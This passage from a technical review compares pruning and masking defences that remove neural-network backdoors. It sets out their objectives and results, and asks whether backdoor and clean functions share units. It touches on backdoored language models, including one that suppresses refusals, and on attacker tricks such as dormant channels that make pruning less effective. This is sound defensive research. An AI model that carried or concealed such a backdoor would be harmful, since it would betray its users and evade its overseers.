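Chai and Chen (2022), in *One-shot Neural Backdoor Erasing via Adversarial Weight Masking*, identified two situations in which adversarial neuron pruning fails. The first is when very little clean data is available. With only ten images, the perturbed network's predictions spread fairly evenly over all classes instead of drifting to the target class, so the perturbation no longer revealed the backdoor. The second is when the network is small and uses batch normalisation, because each mask entry then removes a whole channel and few channels can be spared. On a VGG network with six convolutional layers, they could not find a threshold that gave both high accuracy and low attack success.

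Their method, adversarial weight masking, changes both parts of the objective. It perturbs the image instead of the neurons, and it gives every single weight its own mask entry:

min over m of [ α·L(x; m ⊙ θ) + β·max over Δ of L(x + Δ; m ⊙ θ) + γ·‖m‖₁ ]

The pattern Δ is the same for all clean images x. The sum of its absolute changes to all pixel values may not exceed τ. β and γ are weighting coefficients. The last term of the formula adds up the mask entries and so pushes them towards zero.

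A trigger works on almost any image, so a search for the most damaging shared pattern should find either the trigger or something that exploits the same weights. If the target class is unknown, the search looks for a pattern that causes any error, rather than errors towards one label. In each round, the method resets the pattern Δ to zero, improves it for ten steps, and then updates the mask for ten steps to make the network resist it. Resetting Δ matters when a network has several backdoors. Chai and Chen planted three triggers in one network, and the method suppressed all of them with 500 clean images, although it looks for only one pattern at a time. Clean accuracy fell from 84.9% to 77.0%. They suggest that once the mask has weakened the response to the strongest trigger, the next search finds another one.

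The reconstructed pattern doesn't have to look like the real trigger. The default τ of 1,000 allows large changes over about a quarter of a CIFAR-10 image, while one of the real triggers had a total size of about 115. The method also worked on WaNet, which has no fixed pattern. With one clean image per class, it reduced that attack's success rate from 99.2% to 7.5% on ShuffleNet, a small network, though clean accuracy fell from 89.9% to 76.4%.

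Chai and Chen include triggered images that already belong to the target class when they calculate attack success rates, so a reported 10% on CIFAR-10 is close to zero by the definition given earlier. They consider a backdoor removed if the reported rate is below 15%, or roughly 6% by that definition.

On ResNet-18 with one image per class, the method left reported attack success between 9% and 11% for five attacks, compared with between 14% and 76% for adversarial neuron pruning. However, the masks also lowered clean accuracy by 10 to 18 points, from about 88%. With 500 images, the drop was 2 to 4 points.

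Chai and Chen also added the components one at a time, and the reconstructed trigger was not always the part that removed the backdoor. For BadNets with ten images:

| Method | Clean accuracy (%) | Reported attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial neuron pruning | 53.3 | 34.4 |
| With soft masks on single weights | 73.3 | 10.2 |
| With the reconstructed pattern as well | 80.4 | 10.4 |
| With the penalty on mask size as well | 76.5 | 9.0 |

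Here the finer masks accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success, and the reconstructed pattern improved accuracy. Against a watermark trigger, the pattern also helped remove the backdoor, lowering reported attack success from 17.9% to 7.5%.

The finer masks also make the result harder to interpret. Chai and Chen never round the entries, so the defender does not have to choose a threshold. But unrounded entries rescale weights, so the result is not strictly a subnetwork. Because each weight has its own entry, the method can produce any network whose weights keep their original signs and are no larger in magnitude. This is closer to restricted fine-tuning than to selecting part of the network. In one network they examined, most entries were close to zero or one, which suggests that rounding might change little, but the published accuracies are for the unrounded masks. Chai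 and Chen therefore show that shrinking weights can disable a backdoor, but not that the remaining weights, at their original values, already formed a clean network.

### Unlearning the clean task first

Li and colleagues' reconstructive neuron pruning again uses masks of zeros and ones on whole channels. It damages the network's ability to do its ordinary task, then learns a mask to repair it. It uses no neuron perturbations or artificial trigger.

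The first stage changes all the weights by gradient ascent, to make the loss on the clean examples larger:

max over θ of L(θ)

It stops when accuracy on those examples has fallen to the level of random guessing, which is 10% on CIFAR-10. Call the damaged weights θ̂. The second stage freezes them and trains a mask with one entry per channel, on the same clean examples:

min over m of L(m ⊙ θ̂), with every entry between 0 and 1

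In the third stage, the defender prunes from the original network θ the channels whose mask entries have fallen below a threshold. The damaged weights are used only to find the mask, so the final network is a true subnetwork of the backdoored one. Li and colleagues set the threshold so that clean accuracy, which a defender can measure, dropped by about 2%.

The two stages must work at different levels of detail. If the second stage could also change every weight, it could undo the first. A channel mask has far fewer free values and can only turn channels down. Li and colleagues tested all four combinations of weights and channels against BadNets. Using the same level for both stages hardly affected the backdoor, and unlearning by channels then recovering by weights left part of it. Only unlearning by weights then recovering by channels removed it. The recovery stage is also necessary, because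 when they pruned directly after unlearning, attack success was below 8% for five attacks but clean accuracy was between 12% and 41%.

Recovery may turn down the backdoor channels because they push every image towards the attacker's target class, so turning them down directly reduces the clean loss. A finding by Li and colleagues suggests this explanation. The unlearned network tended to assign clean images to the target class, and its most common prediction identified the target in every test across ten attacks. Li and colleagues instead argue that unlearning mainly erases clean features and leaves the backdoor's features almost intact, and that recovery then reuses the backdoor channels to make up for the lost clean features. This explanation is less simple, and it is hard to see how a channel could make up for anything when its mask entry is near zero.

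Lin and colleagues tested the premise that unlearning spares the backdoor and found evidence against it. They made backdoored networks unlearn clean images and, separately, triggered ones, and measured how much each neuron's weights changed. For the four attacks they plotted, the neurons that changed most in clean unlearning also tended to change most when the network unlearned the backdoor. Clean unlearning also raised these neurons' outputs on triggered images. These results fit the simpler account, in which unlearning strengthens the network's bias towards the target and recovery then removes it. The correlation may partly reflect neurons that respond strongly to any training, so it does not prove that the altered neurons are specific to the backdoor.

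Li and colleagues tested the masks against 12 attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, using 500 clean images. Average attack success fell from 96.34% to 5.03%, and clean accuracy fell from 93.54% to 92.18%. Eight of the 12 networks met the 4-point and 5% limits. Attack success remained between 8.9% and 15.2% in the other four, which had been backdoored with the clean-label, input-aware, WaNet and LIRA attacks. In the same tests, adversarial neuron pruning averaged 14.25% attack success and 90.64% clean accuracy. It reduced the input-aware attack's success to 9.2%, whereas Wu and Wang had reported 0.9%.

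More clean data did not always help. When Li and colleagues increased the number of clean images to 5,000, accuracy against the clean-label and input-aware attacks fell from nearly 90% to below 30%. They suggest that these triggers cover the whole image and resemble clean features, so more unlearning makes the method prune clean channels by mistake.

### What takes the place of the trigger

Adversarial neuron pruning imitates a trigger's effect inside the network by turning neurons up or down until the network assigns clean images to the target class. Adversarial weight masking imitates the trigger itself by adding a pattern to the image. Dunnett and colleagues later extended this by making a separate pattern for each image, using a second mask that keeps the suspected backdoor units. Reconstructive neuron pruning weakens the clean task until the network's bias toward the target class appears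 on ordinary images, so it doesn't need to imitate a trigger.

Each substitute works only if it affects the same units as the real trigger, and the defender cannot check whether it does. For example, the attacker of one of Li and colleagues' 12 networks had used feature collision, which makes the backdoor's internal features resemble those of clean images. Adversarial neuron pruning left attack success at 74.8% and reduced clean accuracy from 94.7% to 82.0%. Reconstructive neuron pruning, which also masks whole channels and used the same number of clean images, reduced attack success to 1.8% and kept accuracy at 90.9%. A good mask therefore existed that adversarial neuron pruning did not find, so its poor result did not mean that the backdoor and the clean task were inseparable.

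## Do the backdoor and the clean task use different units?

An experimenter who planted a backdoor has the trigger, and so can measure each unit's part in the attack instead of guessing at it. The simplest measurement is how much the trigger changes a unit's output. Zheng and colleagues call this the trigger-activated change. For channel k it is

T_k = (1/N) Σ_i ‖F_k(x̂_i) − F_k(x_i)‖

where x_i is a clean test image, x̂_i is the same image with the trigger added, and F_k is the channel's output at every position in the image. This is the change they compared with their sensitivity score, and they took the channels with exceptionally large values to be the likely backdoor channels.

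Other papers use variants of this quantity. In 2019, Wang and colleagues pruned neurons by the gap between their average output on clean images and on images with a reconstructed trigger, as *Bypassing Backdoor Detection Algorithms in Deep Learning* (2019) describes. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) applies the idea to language models. It averages the change in a whole layer's activations to get one vector per trigger, and compares two triggers by the angle between their vectors. These versions average the changes before taking their magnitude, so opposite changes cancel. If a trigger raises a channel's output by 3 on half the images and lowers it by 3 on the other half, Zheng and colleagues' formula gives 3 and the averaged versions give 0.

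The true change requires the real trigger, which a defender does not have. Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation*, estimate the change in the last hidden layer instead. They look for the smallest vector s that moves every clean example into a class t:

minimise ½‖s‖² subject to (w_t − w_j)·(h_i + s) ≥ 0 for every example i and every other class j

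Here h_i is the last hidden layer's output for example i, and w_j holds the final layer's weights for class j. A trigger alters the image only slightly, so it should also change the hidden layer's output only slightly, but by enough to change the answer. The vector of changes needed to switch the answer to the target class should therefore be unusually short, and it was in all 18 backdoored networks tested. The units with the largest entries in that vector were also mostly the ones the trigger actually changed most.

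Pruning those units still left much of the backdoor in place. At a pruning ratio of 20%, attack success averaged 46.0% on CIFAR-10, ranging from 0.3% for the input-aware attack to 87.6% for LIRA. On German traffic signs it averaged 35.0%. Errors in the estimate may explain part of this. The other likely reason is that a large change in a unit's output doesn't always affect the network's answer much, because later weights may not pass the change on, or other units may carry the same signal.

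### What each filter contributes to each task

A more direct test is to switch a filter off and see which task suffers. Li, Jiang and Yi, whose work on weight size came up earlier, define two numbers for each filter:

- clean loss change = (loss on clean images without the filter) − (loss on clean images with it)
- backdoor loss change = (loss on triggered images without the filter) − (loss on triggered images with it)

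The backdoor loss treats the attacker's label as correct, so it rises when the attack becomes less effective. A filter therefore helps the attack if removing it raises the backdoor loss, and helps the ordinary task if removing it raises the clean loss. A negative change means the network does slightly better at the corresponding task without the filter.

With a small threshold for each number, every filter falls into one of four groups:

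| | Clean task barely affected | Clean task harmed |
|---|---|---|
| **Backdoor harmed** | Backdoor filter | Hybrid filter |
| **Backdoor barely affected** | Redundant filter | Clean filter |

In two studies of backdoored ResNet-18 networks, the hybrid group was not empty, so the two tasks shared some filters. Li, Jiang and Yi plotted both numbers for filters in shallow and deep layers of networks with six different backdoors: BadNets, Blended, clean-label, input-aware, WaNet and Trojan, which designs its trigger to excite chosen neurons. For some filters, both numbers were positive, so removing any one of them harmed both tasks. Li, Yu and Yi (2024), in *Rethinking Pruning for Backdoor Mitigation*, made the same plot for all four blocks of a backdoored ResNet-18 and also found filters that served both tasks.

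Neither paper counts the hybrid filters, and a count would depend heavily on the thresholds. With thresholds of zero, even a filter that raises both losses by a trivial amount is a hybrid. The plots therefore show that the filters do not split perfectly, but they do not show how much of the backdoor depends on shared filters.

The location of the backdoor filters seems to depend on the trigger. Li, Yu and Yi prune only the last two blocks for most attacks. For Blended and WaNet they prune all four, because those triggers cover the whole image and, they say, lead to more backdoor neurons in the shallow layers. Pruning those layers could do more harm to the clean task, since Li, Jiang and Yi give the first convolutional layer as an example of where hybrid filters may be critical to it.

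Li, Jiang and Yi suppose, but do not test, that the weights inside a hybrid filter still divide into backdoor weights and clean weights. If they are right, a mask on single weights could separate the two, but a mask on whole filters could not.

### Why the scores do not add up

Li, Yu and Yi point out that using both numbers for every filter to find and remove those that matter only to the backdoor does not work reliably, because the effect of removing several filters is not the sum of their separate effects.

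An invented example shows how far off the sum can be. Suppose that on triggered images the target class would score 5 points below the highest-scoring other class without the backdoor, and that two backdoor filters each add 10 points to the target's score. The target then leads by 15 points. With two classes, the loss is log(1 + e^(−lead)).

| Filters removed | Lead of the target class | Backdoor loss |
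|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 0.0000003 |
| Either one | 5 | 0.007 |
| Both | −5 | 5.007 |

Each of the two filters has a backdoor loss change of about 0.007, so both look unnecessary. Their scores add up to 0.013, but removing both raises the loss by 5 and ends the attack. The same can happen to the clean task. Filters that each look unnecessary may compensate for one another, in which case accuracy collapses when all of them are removed.

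The sum can also be too high. If the trigger's signal has to pass through one filter and then another, removing either one stops it. Each filter therefore gets the full score, even though removing both has no more effect than removing one.

The four labels describe a filter's role while all the other filters are present, so they can change as pruning proceeds. For instance, Li, Jiang and Yi suggest that some hybrid filters become backdoor filters once the clean neurons around them are weakened.

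### Backdoor filters have larger weights than their clean role predicts

Networks usually train with weight decay, which shrinks any weight that does not earn its keep. A filter's norm, the overall size of its weights, therefore tends to grow with its importance. In a filter that serves the backdoor, only part of the weights help the clean task. If C is the increasing function that links norm to clean loss change in ordinary filters, then

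clean loss change = C(‖clean part of the filter‖) ≤ C(‖whole filter‖)

and the filter is larger than its clean role would predict. This would explain the large weights that Li, Jiang and Yi found in most backdoor filters, though not the small ones they found under DFST and LIRA.

Li, Jiang and Yi built Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning on this finding. It uses only clean images and has three stages:

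1. Clean suppression changes all the weights to raise the clean loss while also shrinking them. This weakens the clean neurons, so that small backdoor filters stand out.
2. The weight penalty learns a mask on the weakened network, with entries from 0 to 1. It minimises the clean loss plus a charge for each filter in proportion to its norm, so a large filter that contributes little to the clean task gets a low entry.
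3. Clean preserving learns a second mask on the original network, with entries from 1 to 2. Here the norm earns a reward instead of a charge, and the entries rise for filters that the clean task needs.

The method adds the two masks and prunes the filters with the lowest totals from the original network, so the result is a true subnetwork. The third stage exists mainly for hybrid filters. A hybrid filter may get a low entry in the second stage, but if the clean task depends on it, its high entry in the third stage raises its total, so filters that only the backdoor needs are pruned before it.

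The researchers pruned 30 filters from each of ten backdoored ResNet-18 networks, using 500 clean images. Average attack success fell from 99.4% to 4.0%, and average clean accuracy fell from 92.9% to 92.2%. (The paper gives the average starting accuracy as 94.4%, which does not match its individual results.) Eight of the ten networks met the 4-point and 5% limits. Attack success was still 20.4% for the network with the DFST backdoor and 9.7% for the one with the LIRA backdoor, so the clean suppression stage only partly made up for the small norms.

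The relation between norm and importance also helps detect backdoors. Li, Jiang and Yi ranked the filters by norm and by clean loss change, and measured how well the rankings agreed before and after clean suppression. The agreement weakened sharply in backdoored networks but survived in clean ones, and a threshold on the drop gave an average detection rate of 98.0% over six attacks. This supports the idea that backdoor weights respond differently from clean ones when the clean task is weakened. The relation between norm and importance depends on weight decay, though, and they found it less clear in networks with less regularisation or unfinished training.

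### Backdoor filters connect to one another

Li, Yu and Yi measured the connection from a channel to a filter in the next layer by the size of the weights that the filter applies to that channel. Backdoor filters had strong connections to backdoor filters in the previous layer, while clean filters had very weak ones. They explain the strong connections as a chain of backdoor filters that amplifies the trigger's signal as it passes through the network.

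Part of this pattern may come from the architecture. ResNet's residual connections add a block's input to its output channel by channel, so a signal in channel 40 tends to stay in channel 40. In the last two residual blocks of an infected network, the trigger activated almost the same channel numbers. Li, Yu and Yi take advantage of this by pruning the same channel from all the layers that residual connections join.

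Their method, Optimized Neuron Pruning, turns each layer or group of layers into a graph. Every filter is a node, and an edge joins two filters that draw on the previous layer in similar proportions. A graph neural network, which passes information along edges, reads the graph and proposes a few filters to remove. Reinforcement learning then trains it by trial and error with the reward

exp(−clean loss change) − exp(−λ · backdoor loss change)

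where λ balances the two tasks. Removing filters that only the backdoor needs earns close to 1, and removing filters that only the clean task needs earns close to −1. The method measures both losses again after each removal, with all the earlier removals in place. This deals with the problem of scores that do not add up, since the reward depends on what the next removal does to the network as it now stands.

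The backdoor loss requires a trigger, which a defender has to reconstruct. The method does this by searching for the smallest pattern that makes the network assign images to a single class. The researchers also ran the method with the true trigger, which comes close to testing whether a good mask exists at all. They tested six attacks on each of two datasets, using a set of clean images 1% the size of the training set. The figures are average percentages.

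| Dataset | Measure | Before | Reconstructed trigger | True trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Attack success | 99.6 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy | 92.6 | 91.9 | 92.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Attack success | 94.7 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | Clean accuracy | 59.4 | 57.7 | 58.5 |

A search that used the true trigger found a backdoor-free subnetwork in each of the 12 networks by removing whole filters. All 12 subnetworks met the 4-point and 5% limits.

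These masks locate the backdoor only roughly. In the last convolutional layer of one network, Optimized Neuron Pruning removed 136 filters, including those with the largest backdoor loss changes but also some clean ones. Fine-pruning removed 88, none of them likely backdoor filters. Reconstructive neuron pruning and channel Lipschitzness pruning each removed 33. Reconstructive neuron pruning did not remove the filters with the largest backdoor loss changes, yet it reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 to 1.5% in the same experiments. Removing quite different sets of filters can therefore disable a backdoor, so the fact that a method removed a filter is weak evidence that the filter belongs to the backdoor alone.

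### Asking for both halves of the split

All the methods so far require only that the remaining network work without the backdoor, and they don't test what was removed. If the two tasks use different units, a mask that preserves the clean task should have an inverse that preserves the backdoor. Dunnett and colleagues based a method on this idea, Invertible Masking using Selection, which is the most direct attempt to separate the two.

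Each unit has two learned numbers between 0 and 1. The number a decides which side the unit is on, and the number s decides whether both sides share it. The unit's entries in the mask and the inverse mask are

mask = σ(k(a − ½)) + s·σ(k(½ − a))

inverse mask = σ(k(½ − a)) + s·σ(k(a − ½))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and k = 20 makes the rise steep. The possible outcomes are roughly these:

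| Intended role | a | s | Mask | Inverse mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean task only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Backdoor only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Shared | any value | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Because σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1, the two entries always add up to 1 + s, so at least one of the two networks keeps the unit, wholly or in part. The method therefore has to put redundant units into one of the three rows, even if neither task uses them.

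Dunnett and colleagues call units with s near 0 "selected", meaning that one of the masks can prune them. The unselected units form a backbone that both networks keep. Dunnett and colleagues did not attempt a full split without a backbone because the mask and its inverse would then have to divide the network into two working networks, each with some units in every layer. That conflicts with pruning only a little. For example, if a mask removed 30 filters, its inverse would keep only those 30, and any layer without one of them would block the signal completely.

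This practical reason is sound, but it makes sharing part of the design. The method can find units that seem to belong only to the backdoor or only to the clean task, but it wasn't designed to test whether the backdoor could work without the backbone.

### How the search works

The search compares the class probabilities of two networks, or of one network on two inputs. If q and r are these two lists, their dot product q·r is the chance that a class drawn from one matches a class drawn from the other. The agreement loss, −log(q·r), is low when the predictions match, and the disagreement loss, −log(1 − q·r), is low when they differ.

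An initial stage uses only clean images to adjust a and s so that the masked network agrees with the original and the inverse-masked network disagrees with it. This puts the units critical to the clean task on the clean side. The search then alternates between two problems.

The inner problem finds a change δ for each clean image, as a substitute for the unknown trigger:

min over δ of [ disagreement(original on x + δ, original on x) + agreement(original on x + δ, inverse-masked on x + δ) ]

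The first term requires δ to change the original network's prediction. The second requires the inverse-masked network to give the same new prediction, even though it lacks the critical clean units. A δ that changes the prediction by disrupting those units would fail the second requirement, so the search favours a δ that works through the backbone and the backdoor side.

The outer problem keeps these changes fixed and updates a and s. It adds up five losses:

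- The masked network should agree with the original on clean images.
- On changed images, the masked network should still give the original's answer for the clean version.
- The inverse-masked network should not give that clean answer on changed images.
- It should instead agree with the original network's answer on those changed images.
- On clean images, the inverse-masked network should disagree with the original.

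A sixth term, λ times the average of s, controls how many units the search selects. As printed, it pushes s towards zero, which would make more units eligible for pruning, but the authors describe it as protection against excessive pruning. In their tests, a larger λ tended to leave clean accuracy higher and more of the backdoor in place, which fits the description better than the formula.

The evidence that the inverse keeps the backdoor is indirect. The defender's method is not given the target class, yet in most cases the changed images were assigned to that class more often than chance. When this happened more often, the attack success rate with the finished mask was also lower. This suggests that the inverse mask directs the search towards the real backdoor. A more direct test would be to run the inverse-masked network on images with the real trigger and see whether the attack still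 worked.

### What the ablations add

Dunnett and colleagues tested parts of the method on ResNet networks trained on German traffic signs, with ten clean images per class. For the input-aware backdoor, attack success after masking was 56.1% without the initial stage and 1.1% with it. The stage made almost no difference for BadNets and two other attacks. For WaNet, it seemed to reduce attack success from 21.8% to 1.7%, but another table in the paper gives 17.2% for what appear to be the same settings, so that benefit is uncertain.

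λ mattered most for the same difficult attacks. Raising it from 10 to 15 increased the input-aware backdoor's success rate from 1.1% to 52.1%, while the rate for BadNets stayed at or below 0.1% up to λ = 25. Results were largely stable for k between 10 and 30.

In the appendix on selection, the researchers counted the selected units in every test and checked whether a larger share of selected units coincided with a larger loss of clean accuracy. The table gives the range over the three datasets. The appendix includes no run with selection turned off.

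| Architecture | Units selected | Units left in the backbone |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 1.1–13.0% | 87.0–98.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 1.7–13.0% | 87.0–98.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.2–5.4% | 94.6–99.8% |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.2–5.7% | 94.3–99.8% |

On Tiny ImageNet, selecting more units was associated with a greater loss of accuracy for all four architectures, with rank correlations from 0.58 to 0.93. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was weak or negative. These results don't consistently show that selection protects accuracy, and a comparison with selection switched off would have been more informative.

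The count shows that the search could meet its goals by assigning only a small part of the network to one side or the other. This doesn't mean the two tasks share at least 87% of the network, because the backbone also contains redundant units, as well as units that serve only one task but did not need to be on either side for the losses to fall. The share of units that both tasks need could be much smaller.

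### Nearly independent or overlapping?

Although their plots suggest otherwise, Li, Jiang and Yi assume in their formal model that the backdoor and the clean task are "highly independent", and they leave out shared parameters. They justify this by saying that attackers design backdoors not to affect accuracy on clean images. But that only shows that the two behave independently, which they could do while sharing parameters, just as two programs can run on the same processor without changing each other's output.

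Training gradients seem to offer better support. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) cites earlier work that identified orthogonal gradients as a key characteristic of backdoor attacks. If the gradients of the two tasks are at right angles, a small training step for one leaves the loss of the other nearly unchanged. However, orthogonal gradients can involve the same weights. In a two-weight network, the gradients (1, 1) and (1, −1) are orthogonal, and both tasks use both weights. Training could then alter one task without the other, but a mask could not separate them because it can only switch off individual weights.

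Li and colleagues, who developed reconstructive neuron pruning, also show the feature maps of one backdoored image halfway through a ResNet-18. After the network unlearned the clean task, the clean features had faded and the backdoor feature was almost unchanged. This is weak evidence that the backdoor and the clean task use different units, because it comes from a single image, and the weight changes that Lin and colleagues measured suggest the opposite.

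Some of the evidence for overlap is also weak. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) studies clean-label backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses. The researchers pruned the second-to-last layer, starting with the neurons that fired least on clean data, and stopped once accuracy had fallen by 4 points. Attack success often did not change, and the two largest drops, of 25 and 28 points, varied too much between runs to count as a consistent effect. The researchers conclude that the trigger uses neurons that the clean task also uses. This is plausible, but they tested only one layer and one order of removal. On ordinary image networks, fine-pruning also left a clean-label backdoor almost intact, but masks chosen with other scores nearly eliminated it.

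The amount of poisoned data may matter more. Li, Jiang and Yi varied the number of BadNets images in CIFAR-10's training set. With 5,000 poisoned images, their method reduced attack success to 0.5% and lowered clean accuracy by 0.3 points. With 250, attack success was still 10.4%, and clean accuracy fell by 6.6 points. They suggest that backdoor neurons blend in better with clean ones when poisoned images are rare. The experiment did not include a search with the true trigger, so the neurons may also just be harder to find.

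A good mask can exist even when the two tasks share units, because pruning has to preserve only the clean task. Suppose a backdoor detects its trigger with the same edge detectors that the clean task uses, then passes the signal through a single later filter that responds only to the trigger. Most of the units on the backdoor's path serve both tasks, so no mask could give each task a network of its own. Removing the later filter would still disable the backdoor without reducing clean accuracy. Li, Yu and Yi's results with the true trigger are consistent with this. They found filters that served both tasks, yet for every network they also found a mask that removed the attack and kept nearly all the accuracy. Attackers who deliberately spread the backdoor through the network try to avoid leaving such a filter.

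## How much of the network has to be removed?

Researchers have disabled backdoors by removing as few as two neurons or as much as four-fifths of a layer, but they have also removed 90% of a network's weights without disabling the backdoor. Much of this variation comes from how they choose the units, how they count them and when they stop pruning.

### Removing the smallest weights

People usually prune a network to make it smaller, and Chen and colleagues studied what this does to a backdoor. They used iterative magnitude pruning, a procedure from research on the lottery ticket hypothesis. This hypothesis holds that a large network contains a small one that can reach the same accuracy when trained alone. The steps are:

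1. Train the network on the training data, which here included 1% poisoned images.
2. Set the smallest 20% of the remaining weights to zero, going by absolute value.
3. Return the other weights to the values they had early in training, after three passes through the data.
4. Train again with the pruned weights held at zero, then go back to step 2.

After n rounds, a share of 0.8ⁿ of the weights is left, which is 10.7% after ten rounds and 0.05% after 34.

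Clean accuracy and attack success both stayed near their original levels until about 90% of the weights were removed. Past 99%, clean accuracy fell below attack success, the opposite of what a defender wants. A ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10 with a coloured patch as the trigger had an attack success rate of 94.49% with 0.05% of its weights left, while its clean accuracy was 11.38%, close to guessing. A standard ResNet-20 has about 270,000 weights, so roughly 135 were enough for the attack.

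The pruned network probably does not assign almost every image to the target class, with or without the trigger, although that would produce the same two figures. Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest pattern that makes the pruned network assign images to the target class. A network that always did so would need no pattern, but the one they found had a size of 29.8, on a scale where the real 5×5 trigger has a size of 25.

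They also compared pruning rules. Removing all the small weights at once again produced a network that kept the backdoor and lost the clean task. So did SNIP, which removes the weights that matter least to the training loss. Random removal did not. Iterative pruning did at 10% and 20% per round, but not at 40%. The backdoor therefore survives extreme pruning only if the rule keeps the right weights, as rules that favour large or important weights do. This agrees with the earlier finding that most backdoor filters have unusually large weights, so pruning that starts with the smallest weights would reach them late.

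Besides the networks that kept only the backdoor, Chen and colleagues describe two other kinds along the pruning path. In one, accuracy and attack success are both high, and in the other, both are low. Neither kind is a backdoor-free subnetwork, so the path does not pass through one. This is likely because every round of training uses the poisoned data. Weights that detect the trigger reduce the training loss, so if pruning damages the backdoor, the next round can repair it. Retraining also changes the weights, so the result is not strictly a subnetwork of the original backdoored network.

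The experiment shows that a backdoor can still work with very few weights. But deleting 135 weights from the full network might not remove the backdoor, because the full network may detect the trigger in several redundant ways.

*ToxScreen* (2026) tested backdoored language models at pruning levels of 10, 50 and 90%. It used five pruning rules, none based on information about the backdoor: removing whole attention heads, whole MLP layers (the blocks that follow attention), the smallest weights in the entire model, the smallest weights in each layer, or random weights. The researchers expected the backdoor to be more concentrated than general ability, and so easier to destroy. Removing whole heads or layers did weaken a backdoor that suppresses refusals faster than it lowered the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. But a second backdoor, which controls the sentiment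 of the model's answers, persisted and sometimes grew stronger as the model degraded.

### Removing the quietest channels

Fine-pruning removes channels in order of their average output on clean inputs. Liu and colleagues pruned only the last convolutional layer of their three networks, and attack success dropped sharply once they had removed 68 to 82% of its channels. Clean accuracy was still close to its original level.

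These percentages are of the last convolutional layer only, which has 256 of the speech network's 1,376 convolutional channels. Removing 68 to 82% of that layer means removing 174 to 210 channels, or 13 to 15% of the network's convolutional channels.

Many of those channels also had nothing to do with the backdoor, because fine-pruning removes useless channels as well. An attacker can deliberately increase the number of useless channels. Liu and colleagues built a face-recognition network to resist pruning, and about 84% of its last-layer channels were dormant on both clean and backdoored inputs. A defender who starts with the least active channels has to remove all of these before reaching any that affect the network's output.

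Pruning neurons in a better order can greatly reduce the number that must be removed. In *Few-shot Backdoor Defense Using Shapley Estimation*, Guan, Tu and colleagues (2021) found that fine-pruning had to remove about 25% of all neurons, while ranking neurons by their contribution to the attack reduced this to about 1% on the same backdoored networks.

They measured this contribution by the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide a joint result among the players who produced it. For neuron i it is

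φ_i = average over all removal orders of (attack success just before removing i − attack success just after)

Separate scores do not add up, and averaging over removal orders helps with this. In the earlier invented example of two backdoor filters, removing either filter raises the backdoor loss by 0.007 if it is the first removed and by 5 if it is the second. If the Shapley value used that loss instead of attack success, each filter would get the average, about 2.5.

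The n neurons in a network can be removed in n! possible orders, so Guan and colleagues sampled 50. They ended each run once attack success fell below a threshold such as 20%. In later runs, they usually put the neurons with the highest scores so far near the front of the order. To measure attack success, they reconstructed a trigger from one clean image per class. After pruning and a short fine-tuning, attack success was below 1% in all ten main tests, and clean accuracy fell by at most 2.9 points.

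The comparison probably makes fine-pruning look worse than it would with more data. With one image per class, a ten-class dataset provides only ten images, and many ordinary neurons may be inactive on all of them. Fine-pruning would then remove these neurons early, which is how Guan and colleagues explain its unstable results.

Even a small fraction of the network can be far more than needs to be removed. *DF-LoGiT* (2026) built a backdoor into an image transformer using just two neurons. Fine-pruning removed 644 neurons, or 3.49% of those counted, before reaching its limit of a 4-point drop in accuracy, but it removed neither of the two backdoor neurons.

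### Learned masks

Adversarial neuron pruning can remove neurons anywhere in the network. For the Blended attack on ResNet-18, Wu and Wang removed 233 of 4,810 neurons, or 4.8%, with their default settings. They also varied the size of the perturbations and the number of gradient steps used to find them:

| Perturbation budget ε | Gradient steps | Neurons pruned | Share of neurons (%) | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
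|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 159 | 3.3 | 65.2 | 93.6 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 188 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 93.1 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 235 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 93.0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 259 | 5.4 | 0.9 | 92.7 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 233 | 4.8 | 0.5 | 93.4 |
| 0.4 | 2 | 239 | 5.0 | 1.3 | 94.1 |
| 0.4 | 5 | 281 | 5.8 | 5.3 | 93.6 |
| 0.4 | 10 | 296 | 6.2 | 31.3 | 94.3 |

A larger mask can remove less of the backdoor. With the larger budget, pruning 296 neurons left much more of the backdoor than pruning 233. The larger set must have missed some neurons that mattered to the backdoor. Pruning it also did little harm to clean accuracy, which suggests that many of its neurons were of little use to either task.

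Attack success can fall and then rise again as more neurons are pruned in a fixed order. Wu and Wang stopped one search after 20 iterations and pruned neurons from the lowest mask value upwards. Attack success fell at first, then rose once they had pruned more than 10% of the neurons. They explain that the search had not yet fully separated the backdoor neurons from the rest. The rise disappeared when the search ran for more than 100 iterations. One possible mechanism is that removing clean neurons lowers the scores of the correct classes, so a weak remnant of the trigger's signal can determine the prediction again.

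A ResNet-18 may need much less pruning than 4.8%. The magnitude-based method in the previous section usually succeeded after removing 30 filters, which are only about 0.6% of the network's neurons.

The right fraction also depends on the architecture. Wu and Wang had to prune at least 5% of ResNet-18's neurons before the BadNets attack success rate was low, but pruning more than 5% of MobileNet-V2's neurons greatly reduced its clean accuracy. Pruning 6% would therefore suit ResNet-18 but damage MobileNet-V2, which is why they set a fixed threshold on the mask values instead of pruning a fixed fraction.

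The effect of the layer is clearest in two small networks trained on the same poisoned set of handwritten digits, with a square in the corner as the trigger. Before pruning, clean accuracy was 98.1% in the fully connected network and 99.3% in the convolutional one, and attack success was about 100% in both.

| Network | Layers open to pruning | Neurons pruned | Attack success (%) | Clean accuracy (%) |
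|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | All | 560 of 2,000 | 1.9 | 93.9 |
| Convolutional | All | 8 of 560 | 0.3 | 99.2 |
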